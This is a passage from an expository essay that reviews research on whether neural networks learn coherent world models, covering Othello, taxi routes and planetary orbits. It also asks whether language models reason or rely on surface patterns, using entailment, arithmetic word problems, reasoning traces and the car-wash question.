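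In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a probe can recover the board with only a weighted sum if it classifies discs as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. A probe can therefore also fail because the experimenter looked for the right information in the wrong form. In 2024 other researchers found that Othello-GPT's computations look more like a large collection of separate rules of thumb than one coherent procedure.

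In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark extended the earlier findings about colours and directions to real geography and history. Their probes recovered approximate latitudes, longitudes and dates from language models' internal states for the names of places and events. Text evidently conveys a rough map of the world, but a probe can't show whether a model uses that map when someone asks which of two cities is nearer.

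Also in 2023, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a model on programs that steer a robot around a grid, and their probes could recover the robot's situation partway through a program. To check that the probes weren't working this out themselves from the commands, they changed what the commands meant and trained new probes for the new meanings, but the new probes did worse. If the model had stored only a list of the commands, probes should have done equally well with either set of meanings.

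### Taxi routes that do not fit one map

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on New York taxi rides, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The networks almost always predicted a legal next turn, but the street plan implied by their routes made no geographical sense.

The test behind this conclusion compares pairs of routes. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones. If the corners or destinations differ, the network should treat the routes differently where the map requires it. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a network trained on the shortest routes between points in Manhattan. The table compares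 this network with the paper's own version, which was designed to have more consistent states.

| Measure | Predicts one step ahead | Predicts eight steps, with matched states |
|---|---|---|
| Complete routes that are legal and arrive | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Current corner recovered by a probe | 92.6% | 96.7% |
| Continuations of one route accepted after another route to the same corner and destination | 10.8% | 14.3% |
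| Differences between two situations that match the real map | 35.7% | 28.5% |
| Real differences between two situations that the network picks up | 21.0% | 20.1% |
| Routes that still arrive despite occasional forced detours | 69.2% | 73.3% |

A probe could find the taxi's corner more than nine times in ten, yet the network made very different predictions about what could follow when the taxi reached the same corner by two different routes. The exact figures depend on a cut-off, because the test counts a continuation as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1%. A network with a correct map can fail this test if it strongly favors one of two legal streets. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticizes the method's sensitivity to such thresholds and proposes a test without one.

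The result for detours doesn't depend on the cut-off. At each step there was a 1% chance that the experimenters would force a legal turn other than the one the network ranked highest. On a route of 40 steps, this leaves about 67% of journeys undisturbed, so if that is a typical length, a single detour was usually enough to make the journey fail. The network had trained only on shortest routes, so a detour was a distribution shift, whereas a driver with a map would find another way.

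Zhong and colleagues think part of the problem comes from training networks to predict only the next token. This does little to make a network's states similar after two different histories unless the next token is the same. Multi-token prediction also trains the network to predict later tokens, which makes its states more similar after histories that lead to the same future.

Training a model to predict several steps ahead can also teach it links that don't exist. Suppose the training data contain the paths A–C–E and B–D–E. A tiny model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, which was in neither path, because both C and D lead to E. On random networks of 100 places, predicting four steps ahead raised the average probability of certain illegal shortcuts from 0.0027% to 0.0104%, and the total probability of legal steps fell from 99.5% to 98.5%.

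To prevent this, they added a training term that compares the network's forecast of a later state with the state it reaches after reading the steps in between. This resembles LeCun's joint-embedding architecture, which also predicts states instead of raw data. The added term reduced the illegal shortcuts, and on the taxi routes it closed about 4% of the gap between the ordinary network's 10.8% and a perfect score. But the network became worse at telling different situations apart. Zhong and colleagues expect the method to help with stories and computer code, though they tested it only on graphs and routes.

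### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between the sun and each planet:

$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as a falling apple. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law.

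A network with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin served as a token, so predicting a planet's next position was like predicting the next word. The network's predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always giving the average.

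They then tested the network with a method they call the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network learns instead of what its states contain. A simple case is a piece that moves along a line of five positions, starting at the first. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both take it to the second position. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, finetune a copy of the network on 100 examples and test the copy on new sequences. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. Many rules fit so few examples, so the rule that each copy adopts depends on what the network learned before. They measure two things:

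$$\text{respects state} = P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishes state} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

Sequence *x* leads to position *φ*(*x*), and the copy's answer is *m̂*(*x*). Both measures are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always gives the same answer is invariant but not selective, so it scores perfectly on the first measure and fails the second.

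On the five-position line, the transformer always predicted legal moves but scored only 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An older recurrent network scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time, and its scores were 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures, training on 20 million games did not improve the transformer's model of the board.

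In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues finetuned both transformers to judge which colour had more discs. The one trained on games was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%, so the first had clearly learned a good deal about the board that the inductive bias probe did not detect. Vafa and colleagues point out that better probe scores went with better results on tasks like this one across five network designs, although the correlation ranged from about 0.5 to 0.97.

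They also found that the networks were instead using which next moves were legal. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and the networks were more likely to give the same label to two boards like this than to two boards with different legal moves. When one network learned to reconstruct boards, its reconstructions often had errors but still allowed the right moves. This makes sense for a network that has to predict only the next move.

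For the orbits, the researchers finetuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions for our solar system were poor, even with 1% of the true forces given as examples. They then used about 9,000 other systems and had a program search for a short formula that fitted the network's predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, and all were wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on the predictions of a simple program that had the true masses and positions.

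A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so no network could work out *m*₁ from the positions, which gave the simple program an advantage. The training examples therefore included two true forces from each test system. The network then only had to learn how the force changes with distance, but it still failed.

They also gave three chatbots of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and a few values of the force, and asked for the remaining force values. Most of the results were poor, although the models must have read Newton's law many times. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models also had to guess that.

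### Whether the network or the test was at fault

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the use of bins for positions. A network starts with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and has to learn this from the data. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a weighted sum of the numbers representing each bin recovered the bin's true position with an *R*² of only 0.86. Positions recovered this way turn a circular orbit into a fuzzy cloud of points, so the network lacks the accurate distances it needs to calculate gravity.

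In smaller experiments with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in this internal map followed a rule:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins (*V*) makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and offsetting that takes about 2.2 times as much training data (*D*). Improvement slowed at larger amounts of data, so more of the same training might not have repaired the map.

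They tried three changes. First, they gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers. This made its errors pile up as it predicted further ahead, until some planets fell into the sun. They then added random noise to the earlier positions during training to teach the network to recover from mistakes. Finally, they let the network use only the last two positions instead of 100. A probe could then recover the force with an *R*² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the network that used 100 positions. A probe could recover the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from the states of the 100-position network. That network had learned to represent orbits by their ellipses, as Kepler did, and it predicted them better than the two-position network.

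It is less surprising that the short history led to forces if we write out what predicting from two positions involves:

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + \vec{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last corrects for the acceleration *a*, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that accurately predicts the next position from two earlier ones has to compute something equivalent to *a*. A weighted sum of the three positions then gives the force, so the probe's success adds little evidence beyond the network's accurate predictions.

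The fix also depends on every sun in Liu and colleagues' orbits having the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the suns ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of ours. A sun's mass can't be worked out from two positions, so a network limited to two positions could not predict those orbits well, even if it had learned Newton's law. Liu and colleagues looked for forces only with linear probes, which they acknowledge require knowing in advance what to look for.

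Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test is at fault because finetuning overwrites the knowledge it is supposed to measure. In their replication, a linear probe on the unchanged network's states predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91 in systems outside the training range. After the whole network was finetuned, the correlation was 0.05. The same kind of probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network had computed some of what the probe needed to predict the force. Finetuning weakened the information about speed and distance in the states but left the information about mass.

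They attribute this to the finetuning examples, which all came from systems whose sun had the same mass and so didn't require the network to preserve a general understanding of orbits. This fairly describes the test on our own solar system. But Vafa and colleagues' search for a formula used thousands of systems with different suns, so narrow examples alone can't explain that failure.

Finetuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernovas badly after training on them. Linear probes recovered almost no information about the supernovas' energy from the networks' internal states, with errors of about 140%. Finetuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the networks learned the task in the process.

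Their evidence that the original network had learned Newton's law is weaker. The probe's correlation was only about 0.4 for Venus, and its error was about 70% for Uranus. They list three formulas that fit the probe's output. One has a 1/*r*² term, but it also has a sine term that they call noise. The simplest is *F* ≈ 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), in which the force grows with distance.

Vafa and colleagues' main observation still holds after both replies. Their network predicted orbits almost perfectly, but when it learned a new task from a few examples, it did not generalize according to masses, positions and velocities. If finetuning erased that information, this is still a problem for anyone who adapts networks by finetuning, the usual method. Their stronger conclusion, that the network had only piecemeal rules of thumb, is doubtful now that a simple probe has found a good approximation to the force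 in its states. Liu and colleagues showed that tokenization can do serious damage, but also that with the tokenization repaired, a network learns Kepler's description of orbits rather than Newton's laws unless the designer restricts the history it sees.

### Keeping track of things in a story

These networks were trained on moves, turns or positions. For ordinary language, the closest equivalent to the taxi's location is the situation in a story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tests whether models keep track of where things are. In one story, Sophia puts a key into a blue basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The question is where the key is. The stories have five levels of complexity, with up to four objects in four places.

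The researchers gave 48 people at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer. After those with very low scores were excluded, people were right 75.3% of the time when they wrote the answer and 79.3% when they chose between two. Accuracy on written answers fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest stories they were shown.

A model's choice was whichever of two continuations it gave the higher probability, one with the character picking up the key from the right place and the other from the wrong place. In the Pythia family of open models, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters, close to guessing, to 89.6% with 12 billion. It reached the human level at 410 million, which is tiny by current standards. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, made almost no mistakes at any level. Replacing "key" and "book" with invented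 words such as "kel", or with unlikely objects such as a cathedral, changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on where keys usually are.

Further training to follow instructions raised the scores of the OLMo 2 models' written answers by up to 52 points but did not improve their choices between continuations. The ability seems to come from learning to predict text, and the later training mostly helps a model express it.

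The comparison with people favours the models, because a model can use every word of the story when it answers, while a person has to remember the story under time pressure. Also, in the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the right answer is always the last place named in the last sentence that moves the object, so a model could find that sentence and copy the place without representing the room. This shortcut would fail if the key were in a basket and someone carried the basket to the attic, because the model would have to combine a fact about the key with a later fact about the basket.

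Tang and colleagues found that the models they tested did something similar. They trained probes to predict which box each object was in from the models' states just before the answer. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes were right less than 30% of the time, though that is better than guessing. Probes that only had to predict whether an object was in the box the question was about were right nearly 90% of the time. The models collected the relevant facts from the text in parallel once they reached the question, instead of keeping an up-to-date list of all the boxes as they read.

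This usually works, but the mark the model puts on removed objects suggests where it will go wrong. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples of each of three situations missing from their original test. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
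| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

When they erased the mark in the failed cases, the missing object came back 59% to 74% of the time in the first two situations, but less often in the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right. This is good evidence for their explanation, since they predicted the failures before testing for them. The larger model made fewer mistakes in every situation. Current models are much stronger than either and often write out intermediate steps, which Tang and colleagues think helps because each step covers only a short stretch of text.

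### A model of the data and a model of the process

In principle, perfect prediction would be enough for the taxi. The state of a process is whatever one needs to know about the past to predict the future:

$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{whole history}) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{state})$$

The probability of any continuation is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A network that gave exactly the right probability for the next step after every history would therefore give the right probability for every continuation, and would treat two routes to the same corner alike. The networks in these experiments were nearly right after typical histories, which is a much weaker condition. Unusual detours hardly affect the average training loss, so training does little to correct the network's predictions after them.

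Even perfect predictions of the orbits would not show that a network had learned the forces that produce them. As long as nothing disturbs a planet, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict the same path, so no amount of data about undisturbed orbits favours one over the other. Their predictions would differ if the sun suddenly lost a tenth of its mass. A network that had fitted an ellipse to the last 100 positions would keep predicting the old ellipse until it had seen enough new positions, while one that calculated forces would need only the new mass. The Keplerian network has a coherent and accurate model of orbits, but it models the data that the process happens to produce rather than the process itself.

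To tell the two apart, someone has to change the process in a way the training data did not cover and check whether the predictions are still right. The theorems about robust agents likewise apply only to agents that cope with such changes. Text describes many such changes, which gives a language model an advantage over the orbit network. But a model can predict nearly every sentence about a short errand equally well whether or not it has learned that some errands require bringing the car.

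## Do models answer the meaning of a question or its wording?

The orbit network fitted its data without finding the forces that produced them. A network that reads sentences can likewise learn a spurious correlation between their wording and the right answers, and ignore their meaning. An ordinary test won't expose this, because the correlation usually holds in the test questions too.

### Sentences that share their words

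"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it has the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that networks trained to judge whether one sentence implies another had learned to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second, a rule they called the lexical overlap heuristic.

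The training data favored the rule. The standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs contains 2,158 where the rule gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one. In 133 of the 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network could handle those with another shortcut, which would leave 128 pairs to teach it that word order matters.

McCoy and colleagues tested what the networks had learned by writing 30 sentence patterns and generating 1,000 sentence pairs from each. The overlap rule gave the right answer for half of the patterns and the wrong answer for the other half. They tested four networks, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. All four were almost always right where the rule works, but they mostly scored below 10% where it fails, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT was wrong on every pair that swapped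 the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

BERT probably had the information it needed, since other researchers had found that it could match verbs with their subjects. Its training on sentence pairs gave it little reason to use that information. Crowd workers also found the test hard and got only 76% right. But they did equally well whether or not the overlap rule worked, so the rule doesn't explain their mistakes.

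McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs like those in their test to the training data. This fixed most of the failures, except in a network that ignores word order and so cannot tell many of the sentences apart. The improvement did not always carry over to patterns they had left out. In one experiment, the added passive sentences never implied their partners. BERT then got 0% on passives that did imply their partners, probably because the new examples had taught it another spurious correlation, that a passive means "no".

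### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

BERT is tiny by current standards, so its failures are mostly of historical interest. Current models are trained on far more varied text, but for many of them this includes instructions that developers produced by filling in fixed templates. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with its subject matter.

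One study describes a question's pattern by its parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same pattern but no meaning, yet a trained model still answered "France". A model that relied on the pattern might also answer "France" to a question about food in Paris.

To study this in a controlled setting, they took pairs of names from a database based on Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. They gave each kind of relation its own grammatical pattern, produced 21,606 training examples, and finetuned three sizes of OLMo-2, a family of open models. The tests used the trained sentence and four rewordings of it. Each test put the names either into their relation's own pattern or into a pattern from another domain, for example a country pair in the sentence for genres. The table gives the share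 of right answers, first for the names' own pattern and then for the other one.

| Version of the sentence | Example, to be completed with "France" | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.92, 0.51 | 0.94, 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.91, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.43 | 0.93, 0.42 |
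| Opposites | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.90, 0.41 | 0.90, 0.49 | 0.93, 0.56 |
| Nonsense | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.63 | 0.84, 0.50 |

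In the first three rows, accuracy was 0.90 to 0.94 with the familiar pattern and fell by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 with the other one. The smallest model also depended heavily on the pattern within a domain. It scored 0.91 when different words followed the same pattern, but 0.53 when a paraphrase kept the meaning and changed the pattern. The largest model's accuracy fell much less with the paraphrase.

These results are weaker evidence about meaning than they look. The Paris example is not typical, since even models without chat training answered nonsense sentences correctly at most 28% of the time. To "lack a detachment" is roughly to be attached, so the sentence with opposites is arguably still about an association. More importantly, Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral sentences that don't state which relation they are about, so after training the grammatical pattern was one of the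 few clues. One test sentence described an association "linking Catalonia with its corresponding", and the expected answer was "Spain". The model wrote "province", which fits at least as well. The experiment shows that models will learn to use a grammatical pattern as a cue if their training data make it one, but not that they would follow the pattern when it conflicts with a clear meaning.

Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions that OLMo-2 had trained on. One task was to label short messages as positive, negative or neutral. For each message, they classed the templates with which a model answered correctly as in-domain and the rest as cross-domain, then tried rewordings of both. With synonyms, OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 0.85 on in-domain templates and 0.48 on cross-domain ones. GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36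 and GPT-4o-mini from 1.00 to 0.44, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

This sorting produces part of the drop by itself. If a template is confusing, the model fails with it, the template counts as cross-domain, and a version of it with synonyms is likely to be confusing too. Any model whose errors vary with wording would therefore show a gap, even if it had not linked grammar to subject matter. The samples also seem to be small. GPT-4o-mini's four in-domain scores for the messages are all multiples of one eighth, which is what eight test cases would give. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, since nobody outside the companies knows whether those models trained on FlanV2. They also tested no models that reason at length before answering.

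Some replies, however, are clear failures. When asked which attitude a cheerful message about art and computer games did *not* express, GPT-4o-mini answered "positive". It missed the negation and answered the usual question about such messages.

### Word problems with new names and numbers

Arithmetic word problems make it easier to check whether wording matters, because the right answer is not in doubt. GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school-level problems, has long been a popular test of reasoning. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models, mostly open models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, along with four from OpenAI. Each model received eight worked examples and wrote out its steps.

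Of the 25 models, 21 scored high on the original problems compared with their scores on the 50 new sets. One explanation is that the models had seen some of the originals, with their answers, during training. Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasized how much scores varied between the 50 sets. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. A model with an 80% chance of solving each problem would typically have a gap of about 18 points by luck alone. The variation shows that a model may solve one version of a problem and fail another, but not that anything about the wording caused it.

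They then changed the number of conditions. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. In a harder version, the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The hardest version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18. Accuracy fell with each added condition, and by more each time.

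The last change added a statement that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such statements lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and the accuracy of o1-preview, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time, also fell substantially. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra statement usually didn't help, although a few weaker models improved considerably.

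Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching problems to solution steps seen in training rather than reasoning logically. They suggested that the training problems contained only necessary information. A network could then learn to use every number in the calculation, which would be a spurious correlation much like word overlap.

### Testing the drop again

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined the claim about names and numbers. They ran 20 of the 25 models again and asked whether the drops were larger than chance would produce. Their statistical model can be written as

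$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 \gamma + u_t$$

Here *p* is the probability of a right answer, and *V* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. *u<sub>t</sub>* is the difficulty of template *t*, which the 51 versions of a problem share. Without it, the analysis would treat 5,000 related problems as independent evidence. γ measures the size of a problem's numbers as the sum of their base-10 logarithms, so each extra digit adds about one. The first analysis left γ out.

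That analysis found a significant effect for 8 of the 20 models. Długosz and colleagues also corrected for testing 20 models at once, since about one in 20 such tests comes out significant by chance. After the correction, the effect was significant only for phi-2, a small Microsoft model whose accuracy had fallen from 60.0% on the originals to 39.7% on the new versions.

They then tried four new prompts on the eight models. Two reworded the worked examples, one of them with headings for the given quantities, the goal and the solution. The other two asked for a short Python program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant with any of the new prompts.

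The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When Długosz and colleagues included γ, the drop stopped being significant for four of the eight models, even with the original prompt. When Phi-2 wrote programs, it solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the new versions, so it could evidently set up the calculations and was making mistakes in the arithmetic.

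This removes most of the support for a general claim that new names and numbers expose a lack of reasoning, but it doesn't prove that there is no effect. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, by about five points on average, and a comparison with only 100 originals can easily miss a difference of that size. But the models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easier numbers, every model would show a drop.

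Długosz and colleagues found that the wording of the worked examples affected the base version of Llama 3 8B several times more than changes to names and numbers, which lowered its score by 7.6 points. The model solved 55% of the original problems with the standard prompt, but only 21% when they reworded the worked examples, and 16% with the headings. Often it produced no answer at all.

All 20 models were open and had fewer than 30 billion parameters. The study left out OpenAI's models and any model newer than those on the original list. It also didn't repeat the tests with extra conditions or irrelevant statements, so the kiwi result had to be examined separately.

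### What an irrelevant statement does inside the model

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, September 2026) tested irrelevant statements with better controls. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems, so Qu and Gomes made new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested statements and a person chose among them. Qu and Gomes also wrote neutral statements of the same length, some of which contained the same numbers. The table shows how many percentage points three models lost, compared with the plain problems, when they wrote out their steps.

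| Added to the problem | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral statement without a number | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A neutral statement with the same number | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| A condition that requires one more step | 3.8 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| An irrelevant statement that sounds relevant | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

Extra text barely lowered accuracy, and an extra number lowered it slightly. The irrelevant statement lowered it three to four and a half times as much as a real condition that made the problem harder. Llama 3.3 70B still solved 78.0% of the problems that contained an irrelevant statement, down from 95.0%.

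Qu and Gomes then looked for where in Llama's 80 layers errors arise. They propose that the model solves a problem in four stages. Suppose Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three and bakes with four, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The model first drops the story, leaving a quantity, two subtractions and a price. It then plans the operations, (*x* − *y* − *z*) × *u*. Next it fills in the numbers, and finally it computes the answer, 18.

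Probes supported most of this order. They could detect names from the story with 78% accuracy until layer 22, where accuracy fell to about chance. At layer 40 they began to detect the problem's numbers at the answer's position, and towards layer 80 they began to detect the final answer. No probe can detect a plan directly, because the same plan can take many forms. Qu and Gomes therefore located the planning stage by intervention.

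Qu and Gomes took problems that the model solved with a neutral statement but failed with an irrelevant one. They copied the internal states for the problem text from the successful run into the failed run, one layer at a time. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. The irrelevant statement must therefore have disrupted the solution between those layers, before the model filled in the numbers, which is where they place the planning of operations.

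They also identified 297 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, in those layers. When they switched these off, the model solved only 2% of the problems it had previously got right, compared with 98% when they switched off 297 random heads elsewhere. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads were off, read samples of the failures. The model had chosen the wrong operations in 91% of the sampled failures with the identified heads off. With random heads off, it had done so in 10%, and most of the mistakes were misreadings or arithmetic slips.

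The attempt to repair the failures gave less clear results. Doubling the output of the heads that pushed the model away from using the irrelevant statement fixed 51% of the wrong answers, but doubling the heads that pushed it towards the statement fixed 33%, and doubling random heads fixed 19%. Almost any disturbance helps somewhat on problems that the model has already got wrong. The test also left out irrelevant-statement problems that the model had got right, some of which the change might have spoiled. The evidence for where the planning happens is good, but the division into helpful and harmful heads is doubtful.

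This account suggests that a model can both reason and match patterns. Llama forms a usually correct plan that depends on the structure of the problem, but a phrase that resembles an instruction to subtract can become part of the plan.

### Right answers with wrong steps

When a model writes out its steps, a reader may be able to check whether the answer follows from the problem. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues tested how often correct answers come with correct steps. They trained small networks (124 million parameters) on artificial word problems, such as counting the organs in the manatees of a salt marsh. A program has a record of which quantities each step needs, so it can check every line.

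The networks were trained only on correct steps, in problems with up to 15 operations. Puduppully and colleagues then gave them longer problems, 4,096 at each length.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The last column is a share of the correct answers, not of all problems. At 23 operations, about half of the invalid solutions had no error that a reader could see without going back to the problem. Their sums were right and they defined every symbol, but some step used the wrong quantity. This can still give the right answer. For example, if a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, using one number in place of the other doesn't change the result. Such coincidences are more common here than in ordinary arithmetic because the problems use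 only the numbers from 0 to 22 and start again from 0 after that.

They also trained networks on damaged steps. Scrambling the words in the first tenth of the sentences left accuracy unchanged, at 60.1% on the longest problems, although none of the solutions passed the check. Another network, trained on steps from unrelated problems, correctly answered 81.7% of the problems of familiar length, compared with 87.6% for a network that wrote no steps. The unrelated steps evidently did not help, and both networks could solve short problems without written work.

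Earlier researchers found that such networks compute only the quantities they need, and took this as a sign of planning. But every training problem asked for the last quantity in the chain of calculations. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem and asked about a different quantity. The networks still answered most of these questions correctly, but in problems with more unneeded information, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the unnecessary quantities were ones needed to answer the original question.

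Puduppully and colleagues warn against extending these figures to the most capable models, which are thousands of times larger than these networks. Invalid written steps also don't prove that the computation inside the network was wrong.

### Which sensitivities hold up

The effect of irrelevant statements has the best support. Two groups found it using different problems, and controls for length and extra numbers rule out the simplest alternative explanations. It holds for open models with up to 70 billion parameters and for OpenAI's 2024 models. Sensitivity to prompt format is also well established for small open models, though whether training can remove it is a separate question.

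The effect of new names and numbers was largely an artefact. Larger numbers, a single prompt format and a small set of original questions account for much of the apparent failure to reason. Phi-2 was the clearest exception, though it struggled mostly with arithmetic. Models do link grammar to subject matter when researchers train them to, but the method of sorting templates does not prove that finished models do so.

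None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know whether those models still subtract the small kiwis or, if they don't, whether they have stopped for the right reason. A model that ignored every odd remark would pass the kiwi test but miss the discount on the phone bill, so a test has to check that models use relevant remarks as well as ignore irrelevant ones. Otherwise, a developer who trains a model on examples with irrelevant remarks may replace one bias with another, as happened with BERT, whose reliance on shared words gave way to a bias against passives.

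## Do models apply facts that a question leaves unstated?

The discount at least appeared in the phone bill problem, but everyday questions often leave out the fact that decides the answer, as the question about new tires does. The best-known similar question, which spread online in February 2026, is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash your car. The Taiwanese reporter 柯 (2026), in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, described a screenshot in which ChatGPT recommended walking, partly because the drive might get the car dirty. When a Taiwanese influencer tried the question, Gemini's reply recommended driving and included a question about whether the plan was to wash the car by telekinesis.

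In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model to choose between walking and driving to a car wash 50 meters away. On the first try, 11 chose driving, the right answer. Over ten more tries each, five models chose driving every time and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people asked, 71.5% chose driving. Perplexity's Sonar first gave the right answer with a bad argument, that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. In its ten further tries, it made the same argument but chose walking every time.

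### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem. They wanted programs to use logic to work out the results of actions. Such a program needs a rule that walking to a shop puts the walker at the shop, but it also needs rules for what the walk leaves unchanged, such as the weather and the car in the driveway. With 20 kinds of action and 100 kinds of fact, that could take up to 2,000 extra rules. Philosophers later used the name for the broader question of how anyone picks out the few facts that matter to a decision from everything they know.

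Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, treats the car wash question as a modern case of the frame problem. The question fits both versions of that problem. Walking leaves the car in the driveway, which is the kind of unchanged fact that troubled McCarthy and Hayes. The question also gives the distance in meters but doesn't mention where the car is, so whoever answers has to realize that this matters.

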